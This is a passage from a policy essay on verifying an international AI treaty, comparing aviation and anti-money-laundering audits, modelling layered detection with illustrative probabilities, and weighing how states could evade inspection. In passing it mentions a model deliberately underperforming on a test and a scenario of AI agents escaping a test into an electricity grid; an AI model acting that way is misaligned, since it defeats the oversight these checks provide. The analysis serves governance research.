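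Costa Rica had held Category 1 since 1996. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA reassessed it in October 2018 and then downgraded it, which let its airlines keep their existing American routes but not add any. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) shows that the country was back in Category 1 by April 2025. Because the rating applies to the whole country, a weak regulator hurts even a well-run airline, which gives the airline a reason to lobby its government for more inspectors.

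The European Union goes further and bans some airlines from even crossing its airspace. Delpero (2026), in *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why*, counted 154 banned airlines after the list's June 2026 update. Some bans cover every airline that a country certifies. In April, Euro Weekly News' *Which airlines you should not fly with in 2026, according to EU* (2026) named Nepal, Angola and Libya among those countries.

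The American approach would be easier to adapt for AI, because a state that failed its audit could keep its chips but receive no more until it improved. Its hospitals and businesses could still use models running in a certified state, much as a Category 2 airline can hire an approved carrier's aircraft. Governments are also more likely to impose a penalty that leaves existing services running.

### How the FATF grades and lists countries

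The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, has 40 recommendations on fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. They require, for example, that banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The FATF and its regional partner bodies evaluate more than 200 jurisdictions. The evaluators, mostly officials from other governments, study a country's laws and then visit to interview regulators, police and banks.

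The money-laundering audits give each country two sets of ratings. The first covers how far its laws and institutions comply with each recommendation, and the second covers effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate and punish money laundering. A country with excellent laws that nobody applies should therefore do well on the first set and badly on the second. Trager and colleagues would judge AI regulators by outcomes in a similar way.

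A country with poor results usually gets about a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on the "grey list", with an agreed plan and deadlines for fixing the problems. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, and the FATF calls on governments to protect their financial systems from the countries on it. North Korea and Iran have been on the black list for years. Banks and investors may become more cautious about grey-listed countries, even though the FATF does not tell banks to stop dealing with them.

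AI has no obvious equivalent of this reaction. A bank that handles dirty money risks a large fine, so it has its own reasons to check the list. A company that buys a cheap AI service from a badly regulated country currently risks much less. Governments would have to create the penalty, through trade rules like those Trager and colleagues propose or by making buyers liable for harm.

### Evidence on the effects

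Audits seem to make governments improve their regulators. The average score of the 159 states in ICAO's comparison rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Among repeat audits, ICAO found that the score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, but fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. The net gain was 4.9 points per audit.

It is much harder to show that the audits prevented crashes. ICAO projected how many fatal accidents there would have been if the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. The actual number has fallen instead. But this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and aircraft technology improved over the same years. ICAO credits the audits with only part of the decline.

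A more convincing study would test whether countries whose scores improved went on to have fewer accidents than similar countries whose scores did not. That is difficult because fatal accidents are rare. ICAO recorded four in 2025, on 38 million flights, so most countries had none, whatever the quality of their regulator. The accident rate fell that year from 2.6 to 2.2 per million departures, while deaths rose from 296 to 387, mostly because a single crash killed 260 people. There would be even less data for judging audits under an AI treaty meant to prevent catastrophes that have never happened.

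For money laundering, the evidence that listing hurts a country is stronger than the evidence that it reduces crime. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The paper adjusted for other differences between countries, but some of the fall may still reflect the problems that led the FATF to list a country.

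A penalty of that size gives governments a strong reason to comply. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They also note that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess, so nobody knows how much compliance has reduced it.

Some of the compliance is probably only on paper. In ICAO's data, scores for the five elements that a state sets up, such as laws, staff and guidance, rose by an average of 9.6 points between 2014 and 2024. Scores for the three that it has to carry out (licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems) rose by an average of 3.7 points. The contrast is sharpest in western and central Africa, where the 2024 average was 83% for aviation law and 36% for resolving safety problems. ICAO also found that air navigation regulators often wrote technical guidance that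 mirrored the audit questions instead of giving their inspectors the detailed instructions they needed on what to check.

In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe an experiment that tested whether firms followed the FATF's rules. They sent emails under false identities to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards require such firms to establish who the client is, but nearly half the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had faced much of the international pressure, followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

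FATF evaluators found the same weakness in 2016, when they gave the United States the lowest mark for making the real owners of companies identifiable. The FATF did not grey-list the country, but this alone does not prove favouritism, because listing depends on results across many areas and the United States did well in others. Still, it is hard to imagine the world's banks treating the United States as they treat a small grey-listed country.

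### Difficulties in applying the model to AI

Auditors need settled standards. ICAO bases its audit questions on a 1944 convention and decades of detailed rules, so an auditor can check, for example, whether a government requires a safety area at the end of each runway. For AI, auditors could already check whether Arden's institute has a budget, legal access to models and the power to stop a release. But they could not say with much confidence whether its tests would detect a dangerous model, because the science of evaluation is still immature. Arden might therefore be certified for having a well-organised regulator even if the regulator's tests did not work.

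Standards also take a long time to reach national law. ICAO adopted rules on air traffic controller fatigue in 2016, and they have applied since 2020. According to ICAO's audit report, only 52% of states had set the required limits on working hours by the end of 2024, and 30% had a way to monitor compliance. Because AI rules would have to change much faster, auditors could check how quickly a regulator updates its methods instead of comparing its rules with a fixed list.

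The balance of power is a more serious difficulty. Costa Rica's airlines need American airports much more than American travellers need Costa Rican airlines, so a downgrade is an effective threat. The United States and China dominate AI, and neither needs a foreign certificate to build advanced models. In figures reproduced by Trager and colleagues, the two countries accounted for about 70% of private AI investment in 2022 among the 15 leading countries.

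Refusing to recognise Arden's certificate would also hurt Boreal's own economy. A ban on goods whose supply chains involve Arden's AI could cover cars, medicines and most software, because companies use AI to design all of them. Arden would probably retaliate, and open-weight models would still cross the border.

International trade law allows restrictions that protect safety or national security, but not disguised protection for domestic industry. Trager and colleagues think their scheme is, at first sight, compatible with that law. Arden might still suspect that Boreal had failed Arden's regulator in the audit to help Boreal's companies. Neither side could easily prove its case because the standards are so unsettled.

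Access to chips is also a weak incentive when the country being audited is a rival of the supplier. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 for strategic reasons that would remain even if China's regulator were well run. Trager and colleagues accept that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for access to such technology. China would have little to gain from passing an audit if it still could not buy the chips.

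Rivals can judge each other fairly when they share a goal. In April 2025 the FAA rated China's aviation regulator Category 1. Both governments want safe flights, and neither gains a military advantage from the other's pilot licences. The United States and China might also be able to judge each other's AI regulators fairly on narrow risks that worry both, such as a private group using a model to make a biological weapon.

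Audits of civilian regulators also miss what governments do themselves. ICAO's founding convention does not apply to military aircraft. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because the rules there are frequently unpublished, which made it impossible to tell a secret rule from a missing one. Boreal's auditors would have the same problem in Arden, and even a perfect audit score would not cover the intelligence service's copy of Heron.

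### Certifying the other states

Defenders of certification can reply that it would be useful even if it never restrained the United States or China. Suppose a third fictional country, Corran, has no AI company of its own but hosts a data centre with 20,000 H100s, which it rents to foreign customers. At 40% of full speed, those chips could reach the scrutiny threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. They could also run stolen models for criminals. Arden and Boreal therefore both have an interest in making sure somebody supervises the data centre.

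The incentives are much stronger here because Corran has to import its chips and its customers could move to another country. Auditors could check whether its authority knows who rents the chips, can enter the data centre without the owner's permission, and followed up the incidents it heard about last year. If Corran failed, Arden and Boreal could halt new chip sales until it passed. This would work only if every supplier kept to the agreement, because Corran could buy from any that didn't.

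Many countries would fail an audit because they lack skilled staff, not because they act in bad faith, and penalties alone would not help them. Even in aviation, ICAO lists a shortage of qualified technical staff among the greatest weaknesses worldwide. AI testers are scarcer than aircraft inspectors, and technology companies can pay them far more than a small government can.

Aviation offers a better response, which is to help countries fix the problems an audit finds. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its staff on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. The country resolved its significant safety concern. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal for regional AI safety institutes to serve states that lack the expertise to run their own. But pooling resources does not guarantee success. Six Caribbean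 countries share an aviation regulator, and the FAA still had it in Category 2 in April 2025.

Corran's government may ask why it should accept auditors if Arden and Boreal do not. A scheme that punished only weak countries would invite the most damaging complaint made about the FATF, and Corran could look for chips from suppliers outside the treaty. To answer that complaint, the two leading states would have to let auditors examine their regulators too, even if no one could do much to punish a poor result. Boreal would also benefit by learning how many testers Arden's institute employs, how long they spend on each model, and whether they have ever refused a company permission.

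## Whether assurance adds up across the layers or fails at the weakest

Chip counts, capability tests, criminal laws and audits of regulators all fail some of the time. Whether a treaty that combines them fails less often than its parts depends on how it combines them. The calculations in this section show how much that choice matters, using illustrative probabilities because nobody has measured the real ones.

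Suppose a company in Arden builds a dangerous AI system. The compute trigger has a 0.9 chance of catching it, the evaluation has a 0.8 chance of revealing the danger, and the use rule has a 0.7 chance of preventing misuse. If the treaty stops the system only when all three work, the chance of success is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50.

If each layer can stop the system alone, the treaty fails only when all three fail:

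1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.99.

In engineering terms, the first treaty's layers are in series and the second's are in parallel. Both treaties could employ the same inspectors, testers and police.

### How the wording decides

A treaty puts its layers in series if it requires the institute to test models above 10²⁵ FLOP and the national authority to restrict those that fail, because each step then depends on the one before. A treaty with parallel layers would let the authority halt any undeclared training run above the threshold, let the institute test any model regardless of compute, and apply the use rules to every system, tested or not.

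In the treaty between Arden and Boreal, testing depends on the threshold, but the use rule in Arden's criminal law applies to everyone. The threshold and testing together have a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 chance of stopping the system, and adding the use rule, with its 0.7 chance, raises the total to 1 − (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.7), or about 0.92. If the danger is an engineered epidemic, however, an arrest afterwards is of little use, and without the use rule the chance falls back to 0.72.

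Parallel layers also stop more harmless systems. Suppose each layer wrongly flags 5% of them, and all the errors are unrelated.

| What it takes to stop a system | Dangerous systems stopped | Harmless systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers flag it | 50% | 0.01% |
| Any two layers flag it | 90% | 0.7% |
| The use layer flags it, or compute and evaluation both do | 92% | 5% |
| Any one layer flags it | 99% | 14% |

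If a treaty restricted a model only when any two layers were triggered, a failed capability evaluation would have no effect by itself, even if the model had just shown that it could help make a pathogen. A better rule might impose a temporary hold when any one layer is triggered and require a second for a lasting ban.

The wording also affects where governments should spend their money. In the series version, halving the use rule's failure rate raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.61, while halving the compute trigger's failure rate raises it only to 0.53. In the parallel version, either improvement halves the chance that the treaty fails.

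### Failures with a common cause

The parallel formula holds only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. Six independent checks that each detect half of all violations would together detect 98%. But if there is a one in five chance that a single event disables all six, they would detect about 79%, and adding more checks with the same weakness could not raise this above 80%. Three checks with a one in ten chance of a shared failure would detect the same share as those six.

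Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that combining AI safety techniques gives less protection when the techniques tend to fail together. If ten techniques each fail a tenth of the time, the chance of all ten failing at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many weaknesses, though they also differ in notable ways.

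They infer that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails for different reasons than those already in use, even over a more reliable one. Suppose a treaty already has a check that detects 80% of violations. Adding a check that detects 90%, but misses only violations the first also misses, raises the total to 90%. Adding a check that detects only 60%, but whose misses are independent of the first's, raises it to 92%.

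Nuclear engineers have long faced this problem. They design power plants with five levels of defence, from preventing faults to protecting the public after a release of radiation. At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, an earthquake cut all six power lines to the site. The tsunami that followed knocked out all but one of the emergency AC supplies and blocked the plant's means of removing heat. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) concluded that the protections at the first four levels were not independently effective. The disaster also damaged facilities for emergency response, the fifth level.

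The agency concluded that the accident had reinforced the importance of layered defence, but that designers must pay more attention to events that can defeat several levels at once. It accepts that complete independence between levels may be impossible, and recommends physical separation, different kinds of equipment, and isolation so that one system's failure does not spread to another.

Algorithmic progress could similarly strain every layer of an AI treaty at once. The AI that inspectors use could be another shared cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If Arden's institute tested Heron with a closely related model, and Arden's authority used another to search the company's records, all three models might have the same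 blind spot. Using models from different developers would help, but perhaps less each year as models become more capable.

### When one state supplies the evidence

Arden's authority reports the compute, its institute tests the models, and its police report misuse. If a private company cheats, each may catch it separately. But if Arden's government cheats, it can tell all three what to report, much as Iraq left most of its weapons programme out of its nuclear accounts.

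Suppose Boreal adds one source of evidence that Arden does not control, with a 40% chance of exposing a violation. If Arden's bodies are honest and the layers work in parallel, this source raises the overall chance of exposing one only from 99.4% to 99.6%. If Arden falsifies everything it reports, the same source raises the chance from zero to 40%. A planner who assumed honest reporting would probably cut this source to save money, even though it is the only check that works when Arden's reports are false.

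Boreal can get such evidence from satellite images, foreign chipmakers' sales records, attacks on its own networks, and its spies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China each run a verification effort based on its intelligence agencies, alongside a joint technical body. The joint body would have to give both countries everything it collected. The draft cites Iran and North Korea as precedents, where national intelligence helped the IAEA.

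Baker and colleagues claim that states could eventually have six "largely independent" approaches to verification. Three are technical (chip security features, network taps and sensors) and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence).

Baker and colleagues note that the technical approaches all need equipment that the inspected state has not compromised, and that they share many of the same security problems. They add that the staff-based approaches all become weaker if only a few trusted people know of the violation. It may therefore be more accurate to treat the six approaches as two groups than as six separate ones.

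Suppose each of the six approaches detects half of all violations, and each group of three has its own one in five chance of failing completely. Each group would then detect 70% of violations, and the two together would detect 91%. Six fully independent checks would detect 98%, and six with a single shared weakness would detect 79%. The 91% may be too high today because the technical approaches are not yet secure.

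The calculation may be too pessimistic in one respect, though, because avoiding one check can expose a violator to another. A state that wanted to sabotage the security features in its chips would need help from people who could later reveal it. An expert in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, but few companies know how to do that, and their staff might also reveal it.

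### An opponent who chooses the route

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, observes that security is harder to design than protection against natural hazards or human error, because an intelligent attacker may think of something the designers missed. Averages are therefore misleading. Suppose inspectors have these chances of detecting four kinds of violation:

| Violation | Illustrative chance of detection |
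|---|---|
| Lying about what a declared training run did | 95% |
| Hiding undeclared work in a known data centre | 90% |
| Declaring a model truthfully but breaking the rules on it | 80% |
| Using a secret data centre | 40% |

If violators chose at random among the four ways to cheat, inspectors would catch 76% of them. A government that knew the detection rates would build a secret data centre, which inspectors would catch 40% of the time. Raising the other three rates to 99% would not change that. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that verification is roughly as reliable as its weakest part.

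Koopmanschap and Barten explain why secret data centres are likely to be the weakest part. As a last resort, inspectors can have a known data centre's power cut off, and treaty members can halt the production of new chips. These remedies still work when a violation needs less compute, but there is no similar fallback for a data centre nobody has found. If inspectors cannot find secret data centres, they monitor only the computing that states choose to show them. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which could be another weak point.

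People use poorly guarded routes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power and more than 80 times the size of the cluster that trained Heron. This shows how many chips can move without the supplier's permission, but it is poor evidence of how China would treat a treaty it had signed, because China never agreed to the export controls.

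Drafters also overlook ways to evade an agreement. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) acknowledged that the institute's draft agreement had not sufficiently addressed illegal training spread across separate computers.

The weakest-part rule has exceptions. Baker and colleagues note that a violator might accept a higher risk of detection if the safest route cost too much. A violator might also break several rules slightly, so that no single check detects the violation. To allow for this, they suggest lowering the limit for each check. If inspectors had to detect an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, they could look for 5 × 10²⁴ in known data centres and the same amount in hidden ones.

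Supporters of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* argue that a hidden project would be too small to matter. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, report that about 99% of relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

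The remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch has counted would be about 300,000 chips. A state that held all of them would have little chance of winning a race against everyone else. But if each were as fast as an H100, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a day. *Plan A*'s argument is therefore good for a treaty meant to keep rivals from getting far ahead of each other, but much weaker for one meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

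### Detection that comes too late

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors who discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provide "information, not a warning". Bunn similarly writes that security systems must detect, delay and defeat attackers, since even the best guards are useless if they arrive after the attack.

Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each week of noticing a secret training run that lasts ten weeks. They have a 65% chance of noticing it before it ends. But if governments need four weeks to agree on a response and carry it out, inspectors must notice the run in its first six weeks, and the chance of that is 47%.

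A treaty can improve the chance of catching a violation in time by slowing the violator. If chip limits stretched the same run to 20 weeks, inspectors would have an 81% chance of finding it in the first 16, while a four-week response could still stop it. Algorithmic progress shortens the run, and after a sixfold gain in one year, the original ten-week run would take less than two weeks, so a four-week response would come too late. Governments could give inspectors more time by agreeing beforehand how they will respond to a violation.

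### Whether combined layers inherit each other's faults

Critics of the layered design worry about gaps, but they also think combining the layers may create new problems, including false confidence, disputes over which layer governs, and higher costs.

Fukushima is an example of false confidence. In his report on the accident, IAEA director general Yukiya Amano wrote that people in Japan widely assumed an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable", according to IndustryWeek's *Too Safe to Fail?* (2015). World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano* (2015) reports that this assumption left Japan unprepared. Boreal could make the same mistake with its six checks. If it believed they detected 98% of violations when the true figure was 79%, it would underestimate the chance of a missed violation by a factor of almost 14 and might spend too little on protecting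 its hospitals.

Extra protection can even make a system less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that putting more guards at nuclear sites might make them less secure. One of the new guards could be working for the attackers, managers who feel safer might take more risks, and each guard might leave the work to the others. Under an AI treaty, Arden's testers could likewise rely on the police to catch anything they missed, while the police assumed that any model on the market was safe.

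Bunn replied that Sagan's result depends on how quickly guards become less effective as their number grows. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn changed only the size of the reduction, making it 15% of the guards' current effectiveness. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly.

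*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a later simulation study, supported two of Sagan's three explanations. This shows that redundancy can backfire, but not that it usually does. There are no comparable data for AI regulators. Bunn recommended learning from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already use to test their guards. Treaty members could arrange harmless practice violations, such as an undeclared training run in a known data centre, and measure how long inspectors take to find them.

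Governments could disagree over which layer governs. Suppose Boreal obtains a copy of Wren, the model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and finds that it can break into well-protected networks. Boreal demands restrictions based on the test, but Arden replies that Wren is legal because it is below the threshold. If the treaty doesn't say which layer prevails, each government will cite the one that suits it. A rule that the stricter finding applies until a joint panel reviews it would prevent a stalemate. Boreal could abuse that rule to delay Arden's products, so the review needs a short deadline.

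Daley describes a related problem, in which verifying one thing better makes another harder to verify. Inspectors who collect more data can learn more secrets from it, so the inspected state restricts their access. Opponents of the treaty can then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access. To use the earlier figures, suppose new sensors raise the compute trigger's reliability from 0.9 to 0.95, but Arden responds by giving foreign testers less access, which cuts the evaluation's reliability from 0.8 to 0.7. The chance that both work falls from 72% to about 67%.

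Technology alone cannot settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. Early in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements. The talks produced no complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Drafters of an AI treaty might similarly drop the layer they cannot agree on, which could disable the rest if the layers are in series.

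Staffing limits matter because every layer may need the same few experts. An IAEA presentation on defence in depth lists independence and diversity among its principles, but adds that the balance of barriers has to reflect finite resources. If one well-staffed test detects 80% of dangerous models, splitting the staff between two tests helps only if each half-sized team detects more than about 55% and the teams make unrelated mistakes.

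Supporters can argue that the layers compensate for one another. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that no single method is foolproof, but argues that one method's strengths can make up for another's weaknesses. It compares a combination of methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a violation goes undetected only if the holes line up.

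The comparison suits the three treaty layers better than it suits six ways of watching chips, because each layer relies on different evidence. A model can deliberately do badly on a test, but this does not change how much electricity its training used. An efficient training method can keep a model below the compute threshold, but an institute can still test it if the treaty allows that. A victim's report of a break-in may reveal a dangerous model that both inspectors and testers missed. A treaty gets these advantages only if each kind of evidence can lead to action by itself.

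### When each side is right

The critics are right about a treaty in which each layer can act only after the one before it, all the evidence comes from the inspected government, and a response takes longer than a violator needs to train a model. Adding a third layer to such a treaty could make it less reliable than it was with two, because one more layer would have to work. Supporters are right when any layer can trigger an investigation or a temporary hold, some evidence comes from outside the inspected state, and governments have agreed on a quick response.

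How well the layers compensate for one another's failures depends as much on who is violating the treaty as on its design. They compensate best when the violator is a private company whose own government wants to catch it, because there may still be other chances to stop the company after a missed test, and least when the violator is a government hiding a small project.

Drafters could find out which case they are in before they sign. American nuclear regulators define a "design basis threat", the number and abilities of the attackers that a site must defeat. A treaty could likewise name the violation it must catch, such as a government that secretly runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency expects regulators to want each hazard analysed against every level of defence. For the treaty, that would mean assuming that everything Arden reports is false and listing what would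 still reveal the project, how soon, and who could act on it. Only a defector, an intercepted message, or an attack that Boreal managed to trace could reveal the intelligence service's copy of Heron.

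## The order in which the layers could be adopted

Governments could adopt the layers one at a time. Even the first will do some good if each layer can trigger an investigation by itself, but if every layer depends on the one before, states gain little until the last is in place. The order matters either way, because some layers need years of preparation and others become harder to introduce the longer states wait.

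### Four places to start

Arden and Boreal could begin with compute. Each would require chip owners to register their chips and developers to report large training runs, without limiting chip ownership or training. They would need chipmakers' sales records, an agreed unit for comparing chips and a national authority to collect the reports. When they later chose a threshold, they would know how much compute companies use, which outsiders have sometimes misjudged.

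The main danger is that states might stockpile chips before the count. Barnett warns that they might do this if they expect a future ban, and that they might not want anyone to track the chips in military data centres. Drafters could reduce the temptation to stockpile by covering every chip sold since a date before the talks began, though this would not catch smuggled chips.

Shared test methods and incident reports require less of governments. Two institutes can compare methods without showing each other a model, and an incident channel needs little more than a phone line and someone to answer it. If AI agents running on Heron escaped from a test in Arden and got into Boreal's electricity grid, an immediate call from Arden would make Boreal less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. But the call would reveal that Arden had lost control of a powerful model, so Arden might not make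 it. A treaty could encourage such calls by barring the use of prompt reports as proof of a violation. American aviation regulators similarly waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Still, nothing in this sequence stops anyone from building a dangerous model, and governments may come to treat the talks as enough.

Use prohibitions are the easiest to announce. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their production or possession, and it did not provide for inspections. Italy ratified it and then used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq, also a party, used gas against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which added inspections, opened for signature 68 years after the protocol. The early ban probably helped make the later treaty possible, but the other layers of an AI treaty must be adopted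 sooner than that.

Negotiating all three layers as one package lets governments trade concessions. One country might accept foreign testers if another accepts a chip registry, and neither can sign only the part it likes. The drawback is that a package takes longer to negotiate. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a compute threshold proposed at the start of talks that long would be out of date well before they ended.

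| Starting point | What it needs first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compute reports and a chip registry | Sales records, a common unit and national authorities | States stockpile or hide chips before the count |
| Shared tests and incident reports | Trusted contacts and a definition of an incident | Talks take the place of limits |
| Use prohibitions | Agreed wording | Nobody can check what governments do |
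| One package | Agreement on all three layers | The numbers are out of date by the time states sign |

States could begin the work in the first two rows at the same time, because the officials who trace chip sales and the testers who compare methods are mostly different people.

### Legal devices for adding layers later

In a framework convention, states agree on aims and institutions first and leave the details to later protocols, which each state can accept or refuse. Arden and Boreal could agree at once to exchange information and set up a technical body, then negotiate a protocol for each layer. But the protocols may come slowly or lack important members. The UN climate convention opened for signature in 1992, but its first protocol with binding cuts, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, took effect only in 2005 and without the United States.

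Treaties often take years to enter into force because national parliaments have to approve them. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally in the meantime. States applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. Chip reporting would suit provisional application, since a state can stop sending reports if its parliament rejects the treaty. Joint testing of secret models would suit it less, because neither side can take back what the other has learned.

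If a treaty sets a timetable for lowering its compute threshold, the threshold falls unless members agree to stop it. Without a timetable, each reduction needs a new agreement, which a state with a strong AI industry can block. Suppose Arden and Boreal halve their scrutiny threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP every six months. After two years it would be about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. But if algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, training a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would by then take about 2.8 × 10²³, which is below the threshold, so even this timetable would be too slow.

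States can also postpone a duty until inspectors can check it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Disagreement over how to measure the explosions delayed ratification, and the treaty took effect only in December 1990, after they had agreed on better verification. Both had said in 1976 that they would respect the limit anyway, so the delay did less harm than it might have. An AI treaty could set a final date on which the duty begins even if the equipment is not ready, so that a government that disliked the duty could not put it off indefinitely by finding fault with each new sensor.

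### How the ozone treaties tightened

The ozone agreements combined several of these devices. In March 1985 governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Two months later, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989.

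The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. Because 1986 was already over when they signed, no country could get a larger allowance by making more. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and members can then vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed. These changes bind every member without a new ratification. In 1990 members replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996.

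Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could use the same division, with states voting to change a threshold and ratifying an amendment to add a layer.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and later provided money to help them stop using CFCs. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Every UN member has since joined.

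Two conditions that helped the ozone treaties do not hold for AI. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs, but a hacking model has no harmless substitute, because the ability that makes it valuable also makes it dangerous. CFCs also leave traces in the air that any country can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned type, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so the ozone treaties are a better guide to revising limits than to detecting violations.

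### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese AI diplomacy has started with incident reporting. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up an incident-reporting channel. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If Heron's agents escaped under an agreement like that, Arden's officials would have to decide during the crisis whether the escape counted.

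The first dialogue took place that month as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Holding it there gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but lets either government ask for lower tariffs or better chips in return for a safety rule. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance, with the American dialogue alongside it.

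The next round was due in November, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting on 19 November, Trump said both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Xi called for coordination on AI security, while Trump opposed global rules that could stifle the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The clearest result was the principle that humans should stay involved in major military decisions.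 News reports on the summit do not mention a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The two countries have therefore begun with incident reports, test methods and a use rule, and have left out compute, on which they are still acting as opponents. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes Bessent saying that China has ordered few of the best Nvidia chips it may still buy, because it is trying to build its own. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. But as China's factories improve, a registry based on the sales records of today's chipmakers will cover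 less and less of the country's computing power.

### Limits at home before limits abroad

A government can regulate its own companies without waiting for a rival. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but Lifland and colleagues at the project wrote in August 2026 that starting with domestic regulation may be better. They believe the US government could make its companies slow down today with almost no preparation, although preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

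Four options have been proposed, in rising order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on running models for customers. One of two longer-lasting rules would then replace the pause. Companies might have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Or they might be allowed to automate AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The most ambitious option is a legal limit on risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

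Lifland and colleagues give a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month as an example of that limit. A company that stayed at the limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11%, which hardly any public would knowingly accept. Nobody can yet measure such a risk with much confidence. The option also depends, as they concede, on a competent and well-meaning government.

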